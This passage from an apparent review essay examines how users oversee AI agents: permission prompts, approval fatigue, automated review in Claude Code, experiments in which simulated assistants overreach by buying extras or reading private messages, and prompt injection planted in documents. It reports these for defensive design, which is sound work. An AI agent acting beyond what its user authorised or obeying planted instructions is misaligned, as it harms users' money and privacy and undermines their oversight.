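Nobody followed up with the participants, so there is no evidence that they later checked more output, tightened a permission or caught another attack. The study's account of vigilance suggests that their caution would fade after a few weeks without problems. Li and colleagues call for research over weeks or months, including on the long-term effects of training.

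Caution is also different from good judgement, since a worried user may reject harmless replies and still approve the dangerous one, or get tired of rejecting replies and switch to a mode that never requires approval. A convincing trial would randomly assign people to receive training or not, wait several weeks, and then give them ordinary work containing some hidden attacks. It would count the attacks they caught, the harmless actions they refused and the settings they changed.

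When asked which protections they wanted, 61.1% of participants chose real-time warnings, 55.8% periodic reminders, 54.1% limits on high-risk actions, and 51.8% confirmation of sensitive actions. Many had apparently learned that agents can be dangerous without learning how harm can spread between tasks and apps. Only 31.7% wanted to keep data and permissions separate between apps, although the attacks included a leak of health information from one task into another.

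Training would therefore need to teach something more specific than general computing skill, which does not seem to make people more cautious. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, people who considered themselves good with technology were no less likely to share outside content or connect other programs. The only significant predictor of connecting programs at work was whether the employer allowed chatbots. None of these studies tested specialists in agent security, so they don't show whether knowing how attackers manipulate agents would help. The software practitioners described earlier had skills that helped them inspect an agent's work, but such skills help only when someone has a reason to inspect it.

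Users' knowledge of their own affairs may be more useful for spotting a bad result. In the study by Li and colleagues, participants who found the agent's output inconsistent with what they expected noticed an attack in 24.3% of cases, compared with 6.9% for the others. This comparison is partly circular, because anyone who notices something odd will also call the output inconsistent. But the household knows which plumber it uses and roughly what he charges, which a security course could not teach. This knowledge might expose a false invoice in a summary, though not a planted instruction to pay it.

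## Setting rules in advance and approving actions one at a time

A household that knows its plumber can use that knowledge to set a payment rule before the agent starts work, or to decide on a particular invoice when the agent asks whether to pay it. It can also let a model decide. These options require different things of the user, although products often put them in the same menu.

A user who sets a permission rule for the send tool, such as "Always allow" or "Blocked", has to predict what emails the agent might try to send over the coming months and accept one answer for all of them. After that, they don't have to think about it again. With runtime approval, the user sees the actual message and recipient, so they don't have to predict anything, but they have to stop what they are doing for each request and read it carefully, even after dozens of others.

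Automated review requires users to trust a model whose reasoning they rarely see. They also need to give clear instructions, because the model has to work out what they authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that the coding agent's reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. If the user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), the reviewer should stop the agent from deleting branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

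### Warnings that phone users stopped reading

Android phones once required users to decide on an app's permissions in advance. Before installing the app, they saw a list of everything it could access and had to accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 others in person as they installed apps on their own phones.

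In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the observations, four of 24 people (about 17%) looked at the list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of the ten who knew about it said they used to look. One woman had once worried about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped worrying.

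Those who did look often misunderstood what they read. Only eight of 302 respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The permission to place calls appeared under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". Thirty people correctly said it let an app place phone calls, but 27 thought it could charge purchases to their credit card. Designers of consequence categories face the same risk, since a plainly worded heading can still mislead people about what the software can do.

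Still, a fifth of the observed group could describe a time when an app's permissions had made them cancel an installation. Many more people relied on reviews, which 71% of survey respondents had read before their last installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that the minority who paid attention to permissions could use reviews to warn everyone else. That can work for an app with thousands of users, but nobody else can review an agent's draft reply to the household's plumber.

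Smartphones have since largely moved to asking for permission when an app needs something, as Wu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025). They argue that this suits phones because an app asks for only a few things, such as the camera or the user's location. An agent may need many pieces of data for one request, and often nobody knows which ones until it has started, so neither approving a list at the start nor approving every item separately works well.

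### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people face too many requests. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 59 papers and 21 agent systems, treat it as the main weakness of approving actions one at a time. Asking a coding agent to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of requests, because the agent may ask about each file, command and outside service. Some requests show only "Allow this action?". The review draws on papers and product documentation, so it explains why fatigue is likely but doesn't measure it.

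Providers can measure how often users approve actions. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Even careful users can have a high approval rate. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person will approve 97 of them, and Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for routine commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they push back when they can evaluate what they see. But they may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach.

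Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study, and partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while automated review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

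The testers added little to the automated review. The automated reviewer caught 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it let through. The remaining 110 would have passed both reviews.

Anthropic published these results to justify making automated review the default. The testers also had little to lose, and someone whose own photographs were at risk might read more carefully. The low stakes don't explain why testers did worse later in the session, since the stakes were the same throughout. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who get through 50 prompts may also be the ones who click fastest, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session.

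Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in the users or their tasks.

Automated review also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's March test, it missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic said at the time that automated review was "arguably a regression" for anyone who already checked every action carefully. It has since reported much better results, including an outside evaluation in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded. Willison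 wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude Code users, but he had also predicted a major security disaster involving coding agents in 2026.

### Permissions that only widen

People tired of prompts can stop them by giving the agent broader permission. In the products that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the most common remedy for fatigue was a button that saves the user's approval, such as "always allow". Wang and colleagues use the term "scope creep" for what follows, as each click adds to what the agent may do without asking and hardly anything reduces it again.

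By their count, only two of the 21 systems, OpenClaw and Cursor (through its administrator policy), supported narrowing permissions. This count is strict, since it excludes Claude Code even though they note that users can edit its settings. To do so, however, users have to remember what they allowed and find it. None of the systems showed users how far permissions had grown during a session.

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had, by June 2026, written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed far more than they appeared to. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands,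 and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Auto mode partly reverses this. While it is on, Claude Code ignores the broadest "allow" rules, because otherwise the reviewer would never see the most dangerous commands. It doesn't delete those rules, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who leaves Auto to check each action personally may therefore reactivate a broad permission they gave months ago and have forgotten.

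Wang and colleagues described screening by risk as an academic idea that no commercial system had adopted by April 2026. That was already becoming out of date, because Anthropic had released Auto as a preview in March, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic made Auto generally available in July and in August announced it as the default in Claude Code for individual and Team plans, before the wider rollout to its other apps.

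### One simulated day under three arrangements

The Claude Code figures come mostly from people who write software. Yan compared the same three arrangements in a study of 113 adults in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They were recruited online in August 2026.

Each participant supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The tasks were sorting the inbox in the morning, getting to the airport in the afternoon and finishing the trip plans in the evening. Eleven actions were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach, in which the assistant went beyond what the user had requested, for instance by buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Every participant saw the same plain description of each action, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

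- **Approval of every action:** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** 44 people decided only what a model referred to them. The model had judged each action once, before the study. It allowed eight and flagged ten, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Users' own rules:** 35 people first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and always ran.

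| Outcome | Approval of every action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach actions that ran, per person (out of 7) | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Approval requests, per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjusting for the action and the order in which it appeared, Yan estimated that they trailed people who approved actions one at a time by 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and those with automated review by 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8). Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups, so individual approval and automated review did not simply block everything.

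Rules reduced the number of requests, but they didn't reliably save time over approving every action, because participants first had to set them. Rules may save time over weeks of use, since users set them only once and they keep reducing requests.

The weak protection came mostly from what happened after the rules were in place. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. With 35 people and seven overreach actions each, there were 245 chances for something unwanted to happen. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent the remaining 199 to the user, who approved 133. The share that ran is therefore:

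share that ran = share allowed by rule + share asked × approval rate

= 15/245 + (199/245) × (133/199) ≈ 0.06 + 0.54 = 0.60

Nearly all of that 60% comes from the second term. The people who decided on every action individually approved 40.3% of overreach. If the rule writers had approved at that rate, the total would have been 15/245 + (199/245) × 0.403, or about 39%. Their rules would then have protected them about as well as deciding on each action did.

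The table shows how often participants in each group approved the seven actions when the assistant asked.

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
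| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The automated review column suggests that better detection alone may not solve the problem. The model flagged every overreach action, but the users still approved 46% of them. A product could block whatever the model flags instead of asking, but here that would also have stopped three necessary actions, including the $35 ride to the airport. The model's perfect record on overreach also comes from only seven clearly described actions, so it is weak evidence of how often such a reviewer would miss something in real use.

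Whether all seven actions count as "overreach" is debatable. Yan defined the term by what the task required, and participants approved the call to the airport in 98 of 109 prompts, so most of them evidently welcomed it. The pattern still holds without that action, with approval rates of 32%, 40% and 61%.

The study has other weaknesses that are harder to dismiss. It is a single-author preprint covering one simulated day, in which participants couldn't lose real money or mail. They may have approved a lounge pass more readily because they weren't paying for it, although that applied to all three groups. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from approving every action remained statistically significant, but the difference from automated review did not.

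Yan also recruited more than half of the rule writers later, when every new participant joined that group. Among the original, randomly assigned participants, the gap between writing rules and approving every action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points. The late recruitment therefore probably didn't create the result, but that comparison included only 16 rule writers.

The study did not ask people for their reasons, so it is unknown why the rule writers approved so much. Their higher approval rate could be partly a selection effect, since anyone who had chosen "never" for a category was no longer asked about it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 60% of actions that ran is a share of all 245, including those the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had just set four rules felt they had already dealt with safety. The rule writers reported feeling about as much in control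 as the other groups.

### Preferring and committing

Participants' answers before the simulated day show how hard it is to turn a preference into a rule. Everyone first judged two examples in each category, such as an assistant that pays a small necessary fee and one that buys an optional extra nobody requested. In 22 cases, a rule writer gave the same firm answer to both examples, either "do it automatically" or "never". They set the matching rule in only 11 of these cases, and in ten of the others they chose "ask".

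Some rule writers also softened their refusals during the day. In 56 cases, a rule writer had said beforehand that the assistant should never do something like the action in question, had then chosen "ask" for its category, and was later asked to approve it. They approved it in 24. These approvals didn't break their rules, since "ask" left the decision open. They may have had good reasons to reconsider, or they may have found a specific, polite request harder to refuse than a hypothetical one.

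Yan describes this as a gap between preference and commitment, since only a commitment decides future cases in advance. "Ask" leaves every case undecided and depends entirely on how well the user decides later, although it looks like a cautious middle choice between "allow" and "never". If the agent asks too often, approval fatigue makes those decisions worse.

Choosing "ask" was still often sensible, because three of the four categories contained both necessary and unwanted actions. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked both the unwanted lounge pass and the necessary ride to the airport, and an "allow" rule would have let both through. Someone who can't split the category has good reason to postpone the decision.

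The category for private information was different, because both of its actions were overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing else. Even so, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", ten chose "never" and two chose "allow". If those 23 had chosen "never", 32 fewer overreach actions would have run, and the overall share would have fallen from 60% to 47%. But they couldn't know in advance that the assistant wouldn't need private information, since it might have had to find a hotel address in their messages.

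Yan suggests that products show what a rule would do before the user chooses it, with examples of the actions that would need approval and an estimate of how often they would come up. The person with the inbox and the household documents could then see that "ask" for email might mean 15 questions a week. For actions the user can reverse, Yan also suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel before the action goes ahead. Users would make fewer decisions, but anyone away from the screen would miss the chance to cancel.

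### Lasting permission to share data

The rule writers in that experiment rarely gave lasting permission, but people seem much more willing to give it when asked about one piece of data for one task. Wu and colleagues asked 203 adults in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant by answering 20 questions about requests in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data the assistant requested, participants could choose to share it always, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it.

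The study gave people several reasons to be careful. It began with questions about privacy, which tend to make participants more cautious, and every permission question included a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect unnecessary data. The assistant or its tools did collect unnecessary data in five of the 20 questions.

Even so, 95.1% of participants chose "always share" at least once. At least once, 97.0% shared data that the task didn't require, and 90% did so for at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. Participants also withheld too much, with 91.1% refusing at least once to share something the task needed. No participant answered every item correctly by the researchers' standard.

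That standard is debatable when people refused to share data. Someone who won't give an assistant their child's name may accept that the task will fail, and Wu and colleagues think many of these refusals were deliberate. Sharing unneeded data is harder to defend as a choice. For some tasks, participants first picked the data they thought the assistant required. They shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they mistook it for necessary data, and still shared it about 38% of the time when they correctly saw that it was unnecessary.

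Participants noticed some of the assistant's mistakes. When it asked only for necessary data, 68.0% of them used "never share" at least once, compared with 78.8% when it also asked for unnecessary data. Seeing a mistake seems to make some people more careful, at least while they are looking at it.

On average, participants chose "always share" for 33.8% of the necessary data and "never share" for 10.7%. At those rates, someone who answers ten such requests would permanently allow access to three or four kinds of data and permanently block about one. Agents would therefore gain access to more data over time even if every request were reasonable and no user were tired. The requests and data were imaginary, however, and people who had agreed to train an assistant may have felt that "always" was the helpful answer.

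Participants were most careful with data that was obviously sensitive. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of the items in entertainment but only 22.2% in finance, and they often withheld social security numbers even when the task required them. They overshared the name of an online workspace, which sounds harmless and whose purpose is unclear, in 88.9% of cases. A household would probably guard its passport numbers but be much less careful with calendar entries that show when nobody will be home.

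## Which settings can reasonably be left to users

A household might guard its passport numbers but freely share its holiday calendar. If it left both decisions to the provider, the provider would apply the same rules to every customer. Michael and Roesner point out that much of the work on secure agents takes this approach, with developers choosing security policies for everyone.

A single rule works badly where people want different things. When Wu and colleagues asked participants what an assistant could share, nearly everyone gave the same answer about their music listening history, but they split almost evenly on account credentials and employment details. The standard deviation was 0.125 for music and 0.498 for the other two, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a yes-or-no choice. Either default for credentials or employment details would therefore be wrong for at least 45% of participants.

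Some decisions also depend on facts that only the user has. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone asking a user's agent to forward the details of a family reunion. Perhaps only the user can tell whether that person is a relative. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 21 agent systems, argue that a more capable model would not solve such problems, because the information is missing from its input. They cite research in which letting agents ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74%.

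### A test with five conditions

The evidence in the earlier sections suggests a test for deciding which settings to leave to users. It is a synthesis of that evidence and not an established standard. A guardrail can reasonably depend on an end user's choice if all five conditions hold:

1. The user knows something relevant that the provider cannot know.
2. The product can describe the choice by its consequences.
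3. The user can see the setting's effect.
4. A mistake has a limited cost, or the user can undo it.
5. The effort is proportionate to the protection.

The provider should decide when the user has no special knowledge. If the user has that knowledge but another condition fails, the provider should redesign the control until the user can answer the question. Providers can also offer extra protection that fails the test, such as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, because people who never turn it on keep the standard safeguards.

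Each condition is open to an objection. A provider might say that its model can infer what the user knows, for example by identifying the family's accountant from a year of mail without being given a list. That is true of many facts, and users should have fewer questions to answer as models improve. Wishes are harder to infer. The mail may show that the user has a sister without showing that the family no longer tells her its plans. Letting a model read everything to avoid asking a question also reduces the user's privacy, which some people would not accept.

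Describing a choice by its consequences can create false confidence. The Android heading about services that cost money was in plain English, and many people still misread it. Some permissions become dangerous only in combination with others, so no description of a single setting can explain the risk. Providers should test their wording by showing people a few example actions and asking what the setting would do with each. If most people answer wrongly, the wording is inadequate, even if it looks simple.

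Users can see a guardrail working if the product lets them set it off on purpose, for example by asking the agent to email a test address that isn't on the approved list. A record of blocked actions would also help. Without such features, requiring a visible effect could rule out some of the best guardrails, because users often see nothing when they work. A blocked payment, for example, looks the same to the user as one the agent never tried to make.

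People are entitled to make irreversible decisions, such as sending an angry letter or giving a specialist their medical file. The condition about mistakes doesn't prevent this, because it concerns standing settings, which may cause an irreversible action the user never thought about. If a user wants to send the letter, the product can show them the final text and let them send it. For standing settings, a cap can limit the damage. With a limit of $50 per purchase and $200 per month, a faulty agent can waste at most $200 in a month, whereas 20 bad purchases under the $50 limit alone could cost $1,000.

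How much effort is proportionate is also debatable, because users make the effort now and may never see the benefit. Hardly any security setting would qualify if the test were whether users are willing to configure it. It is fairer to compare the effort a setting takes with the effort it saves. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each decision. At that speed, 15 email approvals a week take about 1.7 hours a year. If a list of approved recipients took five minutes to write and halved the number of approvals, it would make up for that time in about five weeks. Users would also have more attention for the remaining approvals, which is a larger benefit than the time saved.

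### Guardrails that protect other people

The test applies only to guardrails that protect the user. Other guardrails protect people from the user, such as a model's refusal to write a convincing phishing email or help someone track a former partner. Providers can't leave these to the user, even if the user fully understands the setting.

One reason is that people can accept a risk to their own photographs, but they cannot consent to the risk of fraud for whoever receives the phishing email. The other is that the people most motivated to switch off such a limit include those it is supposed to stop. Many harmless users would switch it off too, like the people in Grosse and Ebert's survey who tried to get round a refusal out of curiosity, so a provider could not tell from the switch alone who meant harm.

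These guardrails can also be too strict for some people. A nurse may need to know about overdoses, and a company's security trainer may need a sample phishing email. The provider can check such a person's role before giving them wider access. Checking takes time and excludes some legitimate users, but it means the provider does not rely only on the applicant's word.

Many agent settings protect both the user and other people. A household's inbox may contain letters from friends about their health, and those friends have no say in what the agent may share. An attacker who takes over the agent could also send fraudulent messages to everyone in the address book. Users can therefore reasonably decide how much risk to take with their own files, while the provider keeps a minimum level of protection that no setting can remove.

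### Applying the test

The table applies the test to 11 settings that an adult with a personal account might encounter or want. For the child's account, the user is the parent. "Partly" means the condition holds only in some cases or only if the provider does some of the work. The ratings are judgements, and better controls could change several of them.

| Setting | User has special knowledge | Clear consequences | Visible effect | Limited damage | Proportionate effort | Who should decide |
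|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | User |
| Spending limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | User, below a ceiling set by the provider |
| Approved recipients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | User, with a question about anyone not on the list |
| Folder access | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | User, starting with no access |
| Deletion | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | User if recoverable; the provider requires approval for permanent deletion |
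| Content level for an adult | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | User, within limits that protect others |
| A child's account | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Provider sets protective defaults; parent adjusts them |
| Trusted sites | Partly | No | No | No | No | User names the sites they need; provider screens the content |
| Third-party add-ons | Partly | No | No | No | No | User says what they need; provider vets the add-ons |
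| Network limits | No | No | No | No | No | Provider |
| Spotting prompt injection | Partly | No | No | No | No | Provider; user may report anything odd |

A spending limit is an easy setting to leave to users because they know their own budgets and can check a bank statement. Anthropic recommends manual approval for buying things in Cowork, and a limit would still help a user who approved too many purchases.

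For folder access, Anthropic advises users to consider a dedicated working folder, keep backups of important files and avoid giving Claude access to sensitive material such as financial documents. Copying a few files into a separate folder easily limits the damage from a bad edit or deletion, but it doesn't prevent leaks. The advice about financial documents is harder to follow when someone wants help with their taxes. The product could help that person by prompting them to consider which papers the task needs.

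Lists of trusted sites rely on users' judgment of a site's owner, but someone can be right to trust the owner and still be wrong about whether a page is safe for an agent to read. For example, a household may trust a newspaper, but the danger may come from a stranger's comment below an article.

Add-ons require even more expertise. Anyone can follow Anthropic's advice to use only verified extensions from its directory. But Anthropic also tells users to "carefully evaluate the permissions" that an extension requests, and few people know how to do that. Some add-ons run on the user's computer with the same permissions as any other program, and one plugin can bundle several tools. Enterprise customers can have skills and plugins scanned for malicious content during installation. Households need such a scan at least as much, because they have no IT department to check skills and plugins for them.

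Anthropic advises users to watch for unexpected patterns instead of validating every command, which is sensible because it saves effort. Users know what they asked for, so they may sometimes catch an attack this way. But few participants in Li and colleagues' experiment noticed that the agent was compromised, and scheduled tasks can run with nobody watching. A provider can reasonably ask users to report strange behaviour, as long as its other protections don't depend on those reports.

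Anthropic's advice on when to approve actions manually fits the test better. It recommends manual approval for sensitive accounts, unfamiliar tools and actions that are hard to undo, such as sending messages. Most people can recognise these situations, but they also have to remember to change the mode beforehand. The product could detect many of these situations and switch modes automatically.

### Adult content limits and children's accounts

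Content settings are a hard case because one menu can mix personal taste with harm to others. An adult who wants swearing or violent scenes in a crime story is mainly choosing what they themselves read, but sexual images of a real neighbour also affect the neighbour. Google makes a similar distinction in its Gemini service for developers, who can adjust the filters for categories such as harassment and sexually explicit content but cannot switch off the protection against material that endangers children.

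Some personal settings are harder to leave to users than tone. Someone in a mental health crisis may ask for fewer limits when they most need them, and may not see the effect on themselves. A provider could allow dark fiction at any setting but still respond with care when a user seems to be in danger. The model would have to tell the two apart, and it will frustrate some novelists by mistaking their fiction for a real crisis.

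On a child's account, a parent usually chooses the settings that protect the child. The parent knows far more than the provider about the child's maturity and worries, but may not know what the product can do or see what happens in a conversation. Letting the parent see more would help them but reduce the child's privacy, which matters more for a 16-year-old than for a seven-year-old.

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. At launch, a parent and a teenager had to link their accounts to use them. Linking automatically reduced graphic content and sexual, romantic or violent role-play for the teenager, and only the parent could turn this protection off. Parents could also set quiet hours and switch off features such as memory. Teenagers could end the link, but the parent would receive a notice.

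The design has a good default, but it applies only after the family links the accounts. Experience with social media suggests that few families will. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and that about 400,000 of them, or about 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Parents may behave differently with AI products, and linking an account does not show that a parent changed anything afterwards. Still, a protection that a parent has to set up could miss most children.

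The law assigns some decisions to parents and others to companies. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services aimed at children to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, gives operators of companion chatbots duties that apply whatever settings a parent chooses. When operators know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images.

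Settings for minors depend on the company knowing the user's age. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. Such a system can protect children whose parents do nothing, but it will sometimes mistake an adult for a child, and the adult may have to prove their age. It is probably better for the provider to start likely minors on protective settings and let parents adjust the parts that depend on the child, such as hours of use and difficult but legitimate topics. A parent should not be able to let a chatbot engage in sexual role-play with a child, because that guardrail also protects the child from the parent's decision.

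### Safe defaults and help with exceptions

The simplest way to ask less of users is to give them a product that is safe before they change anything. Defaults differ widely among the products Wang and colleagues reviewed. The coding agent Aider has no sandbox, a closed-off environment that contains an agent's actions, while Codex runs in one without network access. Wang and colleagues describe open defaults as convenient but prone to incidents, and closed defaults as safe but obstructive. Even with a closed default, users must recognise when they need an exception, and a badly designed exception may give the agent far more access than the task requires.

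*AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, helps users make narrower exceptions. A user can write "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule", and a language model turns the sentence into a formal permission for the user to review. If the software blocks an action, the screen shows what access is missing. The user has to check that the translation is right and keep track of overlapping permissions. If two permissions cover October, removing one may leave the agent's access unchanged.

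### Predicting the user's answer

Wu and colleagues tried to predict people's permission choices from their earlier ones. They gave a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, each person's past decisions and details such as age range, education and attitude to privacy. A second program suggested choices based on what people with similar answers had chosen. When these suggestions were reliable enough, the researchers gave them to the language model too.

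They tested the system on 7,563 decisions from 181 people. The table shows how its performance improved as it learned from more of a person's past requests.

| Past requests available for each person | Correct predictions | Refused data that the system would share | Permitted data that the system would withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

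A program that always shared would be right 69.3% of the time, because participants allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions. Without any history, the system was less accurate than this baseline, although it protected some of the data people wanted to keep private. With the full history it did much better, but it would still share about 15 of every 100 items that the user would refuse to share.

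Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system decided only the cases it was most confident about. Those were 25.9% of the total, so the user would still have to answer about three questions in four. The test also included only "always" and "never" answers. More than half of participants' answers about data the task needed applied to one occasion only, and the results don't show how well the system would handle those.

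Prediction accuracy also varied widely between people. The predictions were perfect for 12.7% of users, but only 49.0% were correct for one person who readily shared data in some areas of life and refused in others. Standard defaults pose the greatest risk to people with unusual or finely balanced preferences, and predictions may also work poorly for them.

A correct prediction may also repeat a poor decision. Wu and colleagues' participants often shared data that the task didn't need, and a system that learns from them will learn to overshare. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only show that the user is tired. Attackers could also exploit the learning. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* quotes Brian Sathianathan, chief technology officer of Iterate.ai, who warns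 that instructions planted in a document could gradually change what the system classes as necessary.

Yan suggests a more modest use of past choices. If a user repeatedly approves emails to the same person, the product could offer a rule that allows emails to that person and still asks about everyone else. The user has to answer one more question, but they can see and reject what the software has learned.

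### Learning when to ask

Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) present *Hedwig*, a coding agent that learns how closely each user wants to supervise it. Of the 21 experienced programmers they surveyed first, 11 preferred to check the work at important milestones and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Hedwig separates firm rules from preferences. If a user writes that it must never change files in a certain folder, the program around the model enforces this. A preference such as "avoid creating new files" goes to the model as guidance. Before saving an instruction, Hedwig shows the user whether it has classified the instruction as a rule or a preference.

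For actions that no firm rule settles, Hedwig calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, its sensitivity and the user's past approvals and refusals. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃))

Hedwig scores each action using its features (x), their learned weights (w) and a starting value (b). If the score is high, the action runs. With a middling score, the action runs and the user sees a one-line notice, and with a low score, the agent stops and asks. The weights change after every decision. For example, five approvals for one file make Hedwig less likely to ask about it later, while three refusals for another file lead to closer checks. Users can withdraw one learned permission without erasing the others.

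Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on 11 changes to a small program. They invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, gave Hedwig a history of decisions for each, and gave Claude Code the same preferences as written instructions. Another model judged which changes each developer should be asked about. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked six times and caught all four changes that needed review. Claude Code asked twice and missed two changes its instructions had told it to check. For the permissive developer, no questions were needed, but Hedwig asked four. Claude Code asked none.

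This very small test had no human users, so it shows only that the mechanism can work. Hedwig also leaves the most important job, reviewing requests carefully, to users, since every careless approval makes it prompt them less often. Someone with approval fatigue could lose this protection without noticing.

The timing of questions matters even without any learning. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for the best points in a long task to ask whether the work so far is correct. They first watched eight people supervise agents. These people commonly checked the result, traced the error, corrected it and redid the later steps. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

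The best interval between checks depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how long a check takes. If each step of a 30-step task has a 2% chance of going wrong, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. An early error can spoil nearly all the work if the user checks only at the end, but a user who checks every ten steps and spots the error has to redo at most ten. Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks to minimise the expected total time. In their main study, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes in three kinds of task. Checks during the task were preferred to a single one at the end by 39 participants (81%), and they shortened the average task by 13.54%.

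More reliable agents would need fewer checks, so the ideal spacing will change as models improve. The larger limitation is that the spacing model accounts for time saved but not for harm. Redoing a step does not recall an email the agent has already sent, so a household product would also need a check before any irreversible action. Users still have to recognise the mistake when the agent stops.

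### Asking only when information could go astray

Information-flow checks can remove questions that the software is able to answer itself. Suppose both parents and the doctor may read a medical letter, and both parents and a grandmother may read the family calendar. If the agent writes a summary from the two, the software allows only people on both lists to receive it:

{mother, father, doctor} ∩ {mother, father, grandmother} = {mother, father}

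The agent can send the summary to either parent without asking. If it tries to send the summary to the grandmother, the software stops it or asks the user. The same method can mark outside data as untrusted and stop that data from influencing important actions.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measured how many approvals this saves. For each completed task, they counted the tool calls that broke the policy and would therefore need a person's permission. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, a basic version of the checks reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the completion rate. Their system, Prudentia, tells the agent about the policy so that it can plan around it, and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. On another benchmark, WASP, Prudentia needed no approvals.

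Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data once. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but if the email contains a planted instruction, endorsing it also removes the check on what the agent does because of it. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that people would approve the requests, so their results don't show how well users would decide what to endorse. A family could reasonably say who may read its medical letters, but the provider would have to turn those names into labels and apply them to every tool.

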